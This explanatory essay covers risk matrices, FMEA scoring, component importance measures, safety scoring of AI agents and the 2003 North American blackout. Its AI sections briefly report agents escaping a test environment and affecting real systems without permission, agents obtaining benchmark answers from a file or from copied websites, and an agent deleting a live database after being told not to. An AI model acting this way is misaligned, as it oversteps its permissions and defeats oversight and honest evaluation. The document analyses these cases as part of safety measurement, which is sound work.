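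where z is a constant. The matrix has only four cells. A hazard is High if both values are high, Low if both are low, and Medium otherwise. With z at 0.75 and the dividing lines at 0.5, four hazards come out like this:

| Frequency | Severity | Matrix rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |

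Every Medium hazard has a smaller product of probability and severity than every Low one. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, and this matrix gives its lowest rating to the hazards whose two numbers are closest to equal. The matrix therefore does worse than a coin toss at comparing a Medium hazard with a Low one, since it is wrong every time rather than half the time.

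Negative correlation makes this possible but does not guarantee it. If z is 1.2 instead, the balanced hazards fall in the High cell, and the same matrix ranks every High hazard above every Medium one. The outcome depends on where the hazards lie relative to the dividing lines, and a team without measurements will not know where they lie.

Vatanpour and colleagues point out that negative correlation is common, because safety work has already made many severe hazards rare. They tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that a blood transfusion could transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The ranks of frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still put the real infections in the right order, with larger products in the Medium category than in the Low one. Within the Low category, the largest risk was about 1,000 times the smallest. A reversal appeared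 only when they added invented infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. The test shows that a matrix can rank risks correctly despite negative correlation, but 12 infections with severities assigned by judgement cannot show how often it will.

A better colour scheme prevents the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains Cox's proofs, starts from the modest requirement that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge. Risks with the same product of probability and severity lie on a curve that slopes downwards across the grid, while the borders between cells are horizontal or vertical. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, such a curve would pass through both, and some of the red risks would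 be smaller than some of the green ones.

Cox adds that a small increase in risk should not turn green directly into red, and that equal risks at the extremes should, where possible, have the same colour. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all these conditions. The lowest-frequency row and the lowest-severity column are green, the cell with the highest frequency and severity is red, and the other three cells are yellow. A review published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers found that most of the papers it examined had matrices with inconsistent colours, including red cells with less risk than yellow ones.

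However, the consistent scheme colors every hazard in the lowest-frequency row green, even catastrophes that a company could not survive.

### Why teams still use these tools

Defenders of matrices and worksheets mostly value them for reasons other than accuracy. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but finds matrices very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. Vatanpour and colleagues think matrices help people discuss which risks are high and which are low, but should inform decisions rather than drive them. Even Wheeler, who calls the risk priority number nonsense, concedes that before production, when no data exist, an FMEA can reveal something the team has overlooked and "beats the alternative of doing nothing".

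This is a good defence of the meeting and the list it produces, but both are useful even if nobody multiplies the scores. An engineer who explains why a hose might burst may prompt a colleague to mention a hot pipe nearby, and that exchange helps whatever score they write down. A company can also reuse the list, and VDA QMC recommends starting each new analysis from a baseline that records lessons from earlier products.

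Better definitions can also reduce some of the ambiguity. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows numerical bands, such as a likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year at one site. Two raters with the same data should then choose the same row. They still cannot add up the risks, because a matrix has no rule for how many Low risks equal a Medium one.

NASA ran into this problem with the Space Shuttle. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) reports that FMEA and hazard analysis helped engineers identify many risks, but the qualitative ratings made it difficult to set priorities and impossible to calculate the total risk. NASA turned to probabilistic risk assessment to do both.

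### A part's place in the system

A worksheet has a row for each failure, but the importance of a failure also depends on what the other parts can do when it happens. Suppose a car's electric steering needs a control unit and at least one of two batteries. The control unit fails in 1 car in 1,000, battery A in 1 in 100 and battery B in 1 in 20. If the failures are independent, steering fails with probability

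Q = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0015

or about 1 car in 667. Now suppose a team gives all three parts a severity of 8, because each can contribute to a loss of steering, and a detection score of 5. Their occurrence scores are 2, 4 and 6. The risk priority numbers are 80 for the control unit, 160 for battery A and 240 for battery B, so the team would begin with battery B. Action Priority leads to the same choice, since only battery B is High.

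Engineers use importance measures to account for the system's structure. Rausand's *Component Importance* defines several and uses a system with this layout as an example.

A component's Birnbaum measure is the system's probability of failure when that component has failed, minus its probability of failure when the component works. It equals the probability that the other parts are in a state where this component determines whether the system fails. With battery A dead, steering fails with probability 0.05095. With battery A working, steering fails only if the control unit does, which has probability 0.001. Battery A's Birnbaum measure is therefore about 0.05.

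A component's Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of the system's probability of failure, Q, that comes from combinations of failures that include the component. Steering can fail if the control unit fails or if both batteries fail. The probability that both batteries fail is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, a third of Q, so each battery scores 33 per cent.

Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the system's probability of failure rises if the component has definitely failed. For battery A, it is 0.05095 divided by 0.0015, or about 34.

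| Component | RPN | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control unit | 80 | 0.9995 | 67% | 667 |
| Battery A | 160 | 0.050 | 33% | 34 |
| Battery B | 240 | 0.010 | 33% | 7.3 |

The control unit has the lowest RPN but comes first on all three importance measures, because nothing can replace it. Battery A is the more reliable battery, yet it has a higher Birnbaum measure and risk achievement worth, because losing it leaves the car dependent on the less reliable one.

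A careful team could have noticed that steering survives the loss of one battery and given each battery a severity of 2. The RPNs would then be 80, 40 and 60, which correctly ranks the control unit first. But battery B would still rank above battery A, and no row would describe the loss of both batteries, which causes a third of all steering failures.

The measures suit different decisions. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends risk achievement worth for deciding which parts most need maintenance and reliability checks. For choosing which parts to improve, it uses risk reduction worth, which compares the present risk with the risk if the part never failed. Fussell-Vesely gives similar guidance. Halving the control unit's failure rate would prevent about 33 per cent of steering failures, while halving either battery's rate would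 prevent about 17 per cent. The control unit is therefore the best part to improve first, unless improving it costs more than twice as much as improving a battery.

These calculations need a model of the system and failure probabilities, which may not exist early in a design. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating which components matter most, and then spending most of the effort on data for those. He also warns that the usual definition of the Birnbaum measure assumes that components fail independently. Corrosion in a shared connector, which the table of three components leaves out, could disable both batteries. If that happened in 1 car in 1,000, the chance of losing steering would rise to about 1 in 400, and the connector would account for 40 per cent of it.

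Nuclear regulators have found other limits to such measures. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes one scheme that classes a component as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely measure is above 10 per cent or its risk achievement worth is above 100, among other criteria. All three steering components would qualify. Other schemes use different cut-offs, and the committee considered any choice somewhat arbitrary. It also warned that components that matter little individually may matter a great deal as a group, for example if a plant relaxes maintenance on all of them.

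### FMEA for AI systems

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI systems by first asking at which of four levels a failure arises:

- A technical component fails, such as a model that makes a wrong prediction or a search tool that returns nothing.
- The operational loop fails. An AI agent picks the wrong tool, trusts outdated memory or keeps retrying without limit, although each separate output may look plausible.
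- The agent's conduct breaks a rule about authorisation, honesty, privacy, safety or human oversight.
- The network or its governance fails, for example when a group of agents amplifies an error or nobody supervises them properly.

One incident can involve all four kinds of failure. Pan and colleagues describe security tests in which an agent found a route out of its test environment (a component failure), continued past the intended boundary (a loop failure) and affected real systems without permission (a conduct failure). The tests also exposed weak oversight of the environment (a governance failure). Someone who recorded only "model error" would probably try to fix the model and leave the route out of the test environment open.

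Their worksheet lists causes, warning signs and controls for each failure mode. Two of its twelve rows, in simplified wording, are:

| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, when conditions no longer match those the system was built for | Component | New users, sensors, policies or document collections | Errors on standard check cases; worse results although inputs look stable | Monitor for drift, retest affected parts, handle cases more cautiously |
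| Unsafe actions | Loop and conduct | Ambiguous procedures, excess permissions, a mistaken target, no way to undo an action | Actions outside the task, access to credentials, attempts at destructive commands | Minimal permissions, an independent check before acting, human confirmation, a way to reverse actions |

The row for unsafe actions shows why the levels are useful. Better training might make an agent less likely to delete the wrong files, but removing its permission to delete files prevents this even if the training fails. Pan and colleagues want permissions and checks that the agent cannot override, even if it usually behaves well.

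Unlike a carmaker's worksheet, theirs has no scores for severity, occurrence or detection. That avoids multiplying ranks, but doesn't show an engineer which failures to address first. Occurrence would be the hardest score to justify, because reports of AI incidents rarely record exposure. Pan and colleagues therefore use such reports to classify causes, not to estimate rates.

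## Scoring the harm done by AI agents

Unlike incident reports, a test with a known number of attempts can give a failure rate for AI agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 AI models. They scored the harm the agents did as the probability of a violation times its average severity.

### Two tests and four dimensions

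OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. One of the two tests, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In the other, τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative. A simulated customer asks for a booking, a change or a refund, and the agent has to follow the airline's policy while it edits the bookings database.

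Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. *Benchmark*, a page from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) project, describes the errors. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbade cancelling, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed.

The team ran each agent on every task five times. They also reworded each task in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users, and injected faults such as timeouts into tool calls with a probability of 20 per cent. They changed data formats too, so that a departure at 14:00 might appear as 2:00 PM. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

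They sorted the results into four dimensions:

- Consistency: whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness: whether accuracy holds up when wording, data formats or tools change.
- Predictability: whether the agent's confidence matches its success.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately.

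### How the safety score works

The score is

Safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

P(violation) is the share of attempts in which the agent breaks at least one rule, for example by refunding too much or by opening an account without checking the customer's identity. For severity, the team had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read a record of each attempt and rate every error from 0 to 10. They then converted the ratings into three weights:

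| GPT-4o's rating | Label in its instructions | Examples in its instructions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 | Low | Wrong output, recoverable problems | 0.25 |
| 3.5–5.5 | Medium | Repeated failures, excessive use of resources | 0.25 |
| 6–8 | High | Exposed personal data, security problems | 0.5 |
| 8.5–10 | Critical | Data loss, destructive operations | 1 |

If an attempt includes several violations, only the worst one counts. Rabanser and colleagues label the weights low, medium and high, which are milder labels than GPT-4o's. For example, an exposure of personal data that GPT-4o rates "high" is "medium" in the results.

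Two hypothetical agents each attempt 1,000 tasks. Agent A commits 100 violations, each with a weight of 0.25. Agent B commits 25, each with a weight of 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| P(violation) | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Average severity | 0.25 | 1 |
| Product | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Safety score | 0.975 | 0.975 |

The paper also gives the two parts separately, as a compliance score (the share of attempts without a violation) and a harm score (1 minus the average severity). These scores distinguish Agent A, which has a compliance score of 0.90 and a harm score of 0.75, from Agent B, which has 0.975 and 0.

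The harm score can be misleading on its own. If Agent A committed one severe violation instead of 100 minor ones, its harm score would fall from 0.75 to 0, even though its safety score would rise to 0.999.

Rabanser and colleagues describe the split into frequency and severity as "a mathematical identity, not a design choice". The multiplication is an identity, but they chose the weights and chose to summarise the harm by its average.

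### Small gains in reliability, larger gains in safety

Rabanser and colleagues report that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steeply but overall reliability rose only a little. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Most handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when the team merely reworded the task.

The table compares three models on the airline tasks, using Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

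| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Attempts with a violation | 64.1% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Average severity of violations | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| Safety score | 0.551 | 0.968 | 0.962 |

Whether the reliability gain is small depends on how one measures it. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy nearly quadrupled and reliability rose by about a quarter. But reliability started at 0.70 and cannot exceed 1. Its shortfall from a perfect score fell by 63 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for accuracy, which is a much narrower gap. (Claude 3 Haiku was also a small, cheap model, so the comparison flatters progress on both counts.)

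In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the step from 90 to 99 per cent reliability to be about as hard as the step from 99 to 99.9. If so, it is better to compare how far agents fall short of 100 per cent than to compare their reliability scores. The evidence that reliability has stagnated is stronger on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

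Safety on the airline tasks improved far more. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in almost two-thirds of its attempts and GPT-5.5 in about one in sixteen. The most common violations across all the models were financial errors, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that most violations were of low to moderate severity. But in the airline results, all three models in the table committed at least one violation with the top weight, since an average above 0.5 is impossible without one. Princeton HAL's harm scores for Google's models imply averages from 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

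An average also doesn't show how many violations were severe, medium or minor. GPT-5.5's figures fit five violations in 78 attempts, with weights that add up to 3. Those could be one severe and four medium violations, or two severe, one medium and two minor. According to Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an article about the study, the paper's charts show medium or high severity in 6 per cent of GPT-5.5's tasks and 12 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's. The GPT-5.5 figure fits one severe and four medium violations.

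The results also appear on a public dashboard, Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026 it still listed the same 15 models, none released after May, and did not include Claude Opus 4.8. The dashboard also describes corrections made since the first draft. The team found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from websites that had copied them, and blocked both routes.

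### A scale with a ceiling

The heaviest weight is only four times the lightest, so four botched outputs count as much as one destroyed database. Real losses differ by much more. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after being told not to.

Suppose each of Agent A's violations is a $50 refund error and each of Agent B's destroys records worth $500,000. The expected loss per task is then $5 for A and $12,500 for B, which is 2,500 times as much, but both agents still score 0.975.

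The weights are ranks turned into numbers, so they have the same problem as the carmakers' severity scores. Better weights would help. If the wiped records stay at 1, a refund error should weigh 0.0001, which would raise A's score to 0.99999. But any scale that stops at 1 needs a worst case, and any harm beyond it gets the same weight. Measuring harm in dollars would remove the ceiling, though someone would have to decide what a leaked passport number costs.

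Other researchers keep the scale but average the scores differently. *SHARP* (2026), a study of social harms from language models, uses the average harm among the worst 5 per cent of prompts, and finds that the ordinary average understates these extremes. On this measure, A scores 0.25, because every task in its worst 5 per cent has a minor violation. B scores 0.5, because half of its worst 5 per cent are severe and half are harmless. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) proposes a more gradual version for agents that carry out tasks in many steps, which ranks outcomes by harm and gives the worse ones more weight.

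Both measures break the tie correctly by ranking B as worse than A. But B scores only twice as bad, because the severity scale is still capped. If losses were measured in dollars, the averages for the worst 5 per cent would be $50 for A and $250,000 for B.

### An AI model as judge

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to judge violations "introduces its own reliability concerns". GPT-4o has to decide whether a customer really agreed to a cancellation, or whether a booking reference was enough proof of identity, and people could reasonably disagree about both.

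The GAIA results give a specific reason to doubt the safety scores. Princeton HAL reports scores of 0.99 or 1.00 for all 15 agents. One of the GAIA rules forbids stating false information as fact, yet GPT-4o found no broken rules in 99 per cent of the weakest agent's attempts, even though that agent answered only 12.9 per cent of the questions correctly. Some of its attempts may have ended without an answer or with one in the wrong format, but it's still hard to believe that almost none contained a false statement. GPT-4o probably missed many false statements or interpreted the rule narrowly.

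Singapore AISI (2026) tested three agents jointly with Korea's AI safety institute and found gaps in how automated judges interpreted the agents' actions. The test also supports scoring safety separately from success, because agents often completed a task while reading data they didn't need or sending it to the wrong person.

A judge's mistakes matter more as agents improve. Suppose a judge misses one in five real violations and wrongly reports one in 3 per cent of clean attempts:

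| True violation rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.5% | 4% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 42% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 79% |

An agent that cut its violations by four-fifths, from 5 to 1 per cent, would appear to have cut them by less than half. The test is small enough for people to check every reported violation and a sample of the attempts that GPT-4o passed. Rabanser and colleagues plan to add human checks.

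Errors in the tasks also affect the score. When the team removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, safety scores rose for almost every model.

### Too few attempts to find rare harms

Five attempts at each of 26 tasks would make 130 attempts per model, but the accuracy and compliance figures for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku fit 78, or three per task. The first draft's scores fit 130, so the team may have made fewer attempts for the final version.

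On that reading, GPT-5.2 committed four violations and GPT-5.5 committed five. One more violation in 78 attempts is no evidence that the newer model is less safe. Claude 3 Haiku, with 50 violations, was clearly worse than either.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. An agent that wipes out a customer's records once in 1,000 tasks has a 92 per cent chance of getting through 78 attempts without doing so. If it handled 10,000 customers a day, it would wipe out the records of about ten. Adding new tasks would help more than repeating the same 26, because an agent may do serious damage only in a situation that none of the 26 includes. The tests also use one agent at a time, so they leave out errors that agents pass to each other.

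Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have exposed the weakness in Replit's agent before release. That would have required a test in which the agent could delete a database and did so in at least one attempt, and such a test is easier to design now that the accident has happened.

Two other papers from 2026 try to estimate the probability of harms too rare to turn up in ordinary tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* builds a deliberately unsafe version of a model and uses it to estimate how often the normal version would produce harmful output. It finds that some models that look safe in tests would produce harmful outputs at the scale of real use. The method requires the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI do not give customers, and it too relies on an AI judge.

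*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often a model behaves severely without needing access to its internals. Its method searches for prompts that cause increasingly severe behaviour, raising the threshold in steps. If one prompt in ten passes the first threshold, and a tenth of the prompts that pass each threshold also pass the next, four steps reach behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. The estimate depends on which prompts the researchers treat as normal use. For an agent, they would also have to model the files, websites and customers it will encounter.

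### Safety as a hard constraint

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because averages can hide disasters. They treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, a requirement that good results elsewhere cannot offset. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, a fall in safety from 1.00 to 0.90 would lower the total by only 0.025, and slightly better consistency could hide it.

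This prevents good scores on other dimensions from hiding harm, but the safety score is itself an average. To show what averaging hides, they describe an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1 per cent. That agent's safety score would be 0.99, higher than GPT-5.5's. They say in the blog post that they are "still iterating" on how to measure safety.

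Rabanser and colleagues credit Kaplan and Garrick with defining risk as probability times severity, but Kaplan and Garrick rejected that definition and proposed listing every scenario with its probability and consequence. The paper's charts of violations by severity and by type of rule come closer to that approach, and would clearly show the 1 per cent of catastrophes.

The constraint also needs a threshold. Under a ban on any deterioration, GPT-5.5 would fail against GPT-5.2 because its score is 0.006 lower, a difference that one attempt could explain. Aviation regulators, whose methods the paper cites, set a separate limit for each level of severity, and the limit for catastrophic failures is below one in a billion flight hours. An airline could set similar limits for its agents, such as minor refund errors in at most 2 per cent of conversations and lost records in at most one in 100,000.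 Agent B would exceed the second limit by a factor of 2,500, whatever its average.

The 78 attempts are enough for a rough check of the first limit but almost useless for the second, because checking it would take hundreds of thousands of attempts without a single loss. An airline that cannot run that many could instead deny the agent permission to delete records, or require a person to approve each deletion.

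## The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio touched trees within 36 minutes. Such contacts are not unusual in a North American summer, but these started a cascade that cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Some places had no power for four days, and Canada lost a net 18.9 million working hours.

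### A frozen alarm program

FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron, relied on a computer system to warn its control room when a line disconnected or a voltage left its safe range. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running the program failed, and the stalled program transferred automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

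The operators did not know that their alarms had failed, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, a FirstEnergy operator replied that he had received no alarm and saw no problem. At 15:42, an operator finally told the technicians, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

The regional coordinator, Midwest ISO, was supposed to catch problems that a utility missed. Its software estimated the state of the regional grid every five minutes, and engineers used the results to test whether the grid could survive another failure. Around midday an analyst turned off the automatic runs to correct an error, forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch. The software did not work properly again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began to spread beyond Ohio.

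### From three trees to 508 generators

A power line heats up and sags as it carries more current, so utilities keep the space beneath it clear. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into that space. When a line touches a tree, current escapes to the ground, and a protective device called a relay disconnects the line. Its power immediately shifts to other lines.

| Time | Line | Load as a share of emergency rating | Why it disconnected |
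|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Touched a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Touched a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Touched a tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | About 120% | Relay mistook the overload for a short circuit |

Harding–Chamberlin failed at less than half its rated load, so the tree alone explains its loss. Hanna–Juniper then carried more power, which made it sag further towards another overgrown tree. When it failed, the load on Star–South Canton jumped from 82 to 120 per cent of its normal rating. After that line failed too, the power shifted to smaller lines, 16 of which eventually disconnected. One carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal load for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree, and Sammis–Star disconnected two seconds later.

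The relay on the Sammis–Star line disconnected it even though the line had not touched anything. The relay measured high current and low voltage, as it would during a distant short circuit, and its settings required it to disconnect the line. Over the next five minutes, another 13 important lines disconnected in the same way. The Task Force calls these relay settings a common mode of failure that accelerated the cascade. Without them, the overloaded lines might have held for another 15 minutes to an hour, perhaps long enough for someone to act.

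At 16:10:38 northern Ohio lost its last large line to the east along the southern shore of Lake Erie. Power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit now had to travel around the north side of the lake, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan surged to 3,700 megawatts. Automatic protection systems disconnected lines and generators across the Northeast. By 16:13, 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The cascade stopped where distance had weakened the surges, where a dense high-voltage network absorbed them, or where an isolated area had enough generation to meet its own demand.

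According to the Task Force's simulations, FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed. That is 2.4 per cent of the demand the cascade cut off.

### Adding the downstream loss

Another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, touched a tree that afternoon and disconnected at 14:02. It had the same voltage as Harding–Chamberlin, but its loss had no significant effect on power flows around Cleveland. It did keep Midwest ISO's software disabled for longer, because the software still listed the line as in service. A worksheet with a single severity rating for "345-kilovolt line touches tree" would have rated the two failures equally.

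To include a cascade in a component's risk, the analyst adds the expected loss elsewhere in the system to the local loss:

R = p × (L + D)

Here p is the probability that the component fails, L is the local loss, and D is the expected downstream loss, which is the chance that the failure sets off a cascade times the average loss if it does.

Suppose a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year and costs $10,000 to replace. Its local risk is $1 a year. If each failure also has a 1 per cent chance of starting a $1 billion cascade, the expected cascade damage per failure, D, is $10 million, which adds $1,000 a year to the risk. Making the part free to replace would save $1 a year, while using a sturdier part that is half as likely to fail would save about $500. A change elsewhere that halved the chance of a failure starting a cascade would also save about $500 a year.

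An analyst who adds up such risks for a whole grid must count each cascade only once, under the failure that started it. Otherwise the analyst would count the 2003 blackout separately under Harding–Chamberlin, Hanna–Juniper, and every line that failed later.

Multiplying averages can also understate risk, because the same conditions may raise both p and D. Suppose a failure has a 10 per cent chance of starting a cascade on hot days, when demand is high, and no chance on other days. If one day in ten is hot, the chance averages 1 per cent over the year. But hot lines sag, so half of all failures might happen on hot days. The average chance per failure is then 5 per cent, and the downstream risk is $5,000 a year instead of $1,000.

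FirstEnergy's records would have given a misleading estimate of the probability of a tree-caused outage. The three lines that touched trees had had no sustained outages known to be caused by trees since the start of 2001. But the trees kept growing, so contact became more likely each year.

Grid operators try to limit D with the N−1 rule. The grid must survive the loss of any one element, and operators then have 30 minutes to make it ready for another loss. FirstEnergy's grid no longer met this rule after the Harding–Chamberlin line failed, and the Hanna–Juniper line failed 26 minutes later, before the deadline. The rule protects well against independent failures, which rarely happen within half an hour of each other, but poorly against failures with a shared cause, such as lines sagging into untrimmed trees on a hot, still afternoon.

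### The propagation rate

A cascade can take too many routes through thousands of lines for anyone to list, so Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation*, count failures instead of tracing routes. They model the cascade as a branching process, which is also used for epidemics and family trees. One failure starts the cascade, and every failure causes a random number of further failures, with an average of λ, the propagation rate.

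With one initial failure, the model predicts an average of λ failures at the next stage, λ² at the stage after that, and λ³ after that. If λ is below 1, the average total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

If every failure costs c, a component that starts cascades with probability p has a total risk of p × c/(1 − λ). The part in the earlier example, with a local risk of $1 a year, would have a total risk of $2 if λ were 0.5 and $100 if λ were 0.99. If λ is above 1, the number of failures can grow exponentially until few components are left to fail.

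The table assumes that the number of failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events.

| λ | Average total failures | Standard deviation | Chance that the initial failure causes no others | Chance of at least 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% | 2 in 100 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 37% | 7% |

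Small cascades look much the same in the last two rows. Even when λ is 0.99, about half of all cascades end after one or two failures. The average is 100 because a minority are enormous. An operator who watched only a few dozen incidents could easily mistake a grid with a λ of 0.99 for one with a λ of 0.9.

The distribution develops a heavy tail as λ approaches 1 because a large cascade must continue through many stages, and this becomes more likely as λ rises. With λ at 0.5, the expected number of new failures halves at every stage, so even a cascade that starts with many failures soon dies out. With λ at 0.99, the expected number falls by only 1 per cent per stage, so ten failures at one stage are likely to be followed by about ten at each of the next two.

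For large cascades, the probability of exactly r failures is roughly proportional to

r^(−1.5) × e^(−r/r₀), where r₀ = 1/(λ − 1 − ln λ)

Up to a size of about r₀, the first factor dominates, and doubling the size of a cascade makes it only 2.8 times rarer. Beyond r₀, the exponential factor dominates, and the probability of larger cascades quickly becomes negligible. This cut-off is about 5 failures when λ is 0.5, 187 when it is 0.9, and 20,000 when it is 0.99. A cut-off of 20,000 provides no protection in a grid with 1,000 components, because even a cascade through the whole grid would be far smaller than the cut-off.

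A heavy tail also makes the average hard to measure. To estimate the average number of failures with a standard error of 10 per cent, an analyst would need about 100 cascades when λ is 0.5, 900 when it is 0.9, and 9,900 when it is 0.99. In a grid of 1,000 components with λ exactly 1, the average is about 50 failures, and half of that comes from the 2.5 per cent of cascades in which every component fails.

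The model offers a way around the shortage of large blackouts, because an analyst can estimate λ from small ones. Suppose the records show 100 initial line outages, 30 outages that those caused directly, and 12 that the 30 caused in turn. Dobson and colleagues divide the outages that others caused by the outages that had a chance to cause more:

λ ≈ (30 + 12)/(100 + 30) = 0.32

In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) estimated the model's parameters from a utility's outage data. These estimates average over the recorded conditions, most of which may be calm. Small errors also matter a great deal when λ is near 1, because a λ of 0.91 implies an average of 11 failures and a λ of 0.99 implies 100.

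The same sensitivity makes prevention valuable in a stressed grid. If operators or equipment stop one in ten of the failures that would otherwise follow, λ falls by a tenth. The average cascade then shrinks from 100 failures to about 9 if λ was 0.99, but only from 2 to about 1.8 if λ was 0.5.

The 2003 blackout shows how much the model simplifies. The first four major lines failed at intervals of about 10 to 26 minutes, and then hundreds of generators shut down within minutes, so the propagation rate cannot have been constant. The cascade also stopped before every component had failed, at the edges of areas that could balance their own supply and demand. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that their model poorly represents how cascades stop in this way.

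### What blackout records show

According to Dobson and colleagues, North American records from 1984 to 1998 show that the probability of a blackout falls with its size as a power law, with an exponent between −1 and −2. If line failures were independent, the probability would fall much faster, and a planner could ignore very large blackouts. With an exponent of −1, a blackout twice as large is half as likely. If it also costs twice as much, the two sizes contribute equally to the total risk.

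With an exponent of −1.5, a blackout of exactly 1,000 units contributes about a third as much to the average as one of exactly 100. But the range from 1,000 to 2,000 contains ten times as many sizes as the range from 100 to 200, so blackouts in the larger range contribute about three times as much in total. The average therefore depends mainly on the largest blackout possible on the grid. Fifteen years of records that include one such blackout will give a very different average from fifteen years that don't.

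These figures assume that cost rises in proportion to size. Dobson and colleagues call this assumption conservative, because a blackout that stops hospitals, trains and water pumps over a whole region may cost more per household than a local one. They also say that the costs of large blackouts are not well known.

They take the power law as a sign that the North American grid operated with λ near 1. The records are consistent with that but don't prove it, since other mechanisms, several of which Dobson and colleagues list, can produce similar distributions. The case for planning around large blackouts is stronger than the case for any particular value of λ, because it depends only on the distribution having a heavy tail.

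### Grids that use up their safety margins

Dobson and colleagues argue that economics and engineering push a power grid toward the critical point. While blackouts are rare, demand grows and companies send more power through existing lines, which uses up spare capacity and raises λ. When λ gets too high, blackouts become frequent and utilities strengthen the lines that failed, which lowers λ and restarts the cycle. A simulated grid with slowly growing demand and upgrades after each blackout settled near the critical point.

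A safety improvement may therefore reduce risk only temporarily. Suppose a new line lowers λ from 0.9 to 0.8, which halves the average cascade from 10 failures to 5. If the utility then sells more power until λ is back at 0.9, cascades will be as large as before, and an analyst who counted the halved risk as a permanent benefit would be wrong. Customers still benefit from the investment because they receive more electricity, and Dobson and colleagues warn against assuming that operation near the critical point is bad.

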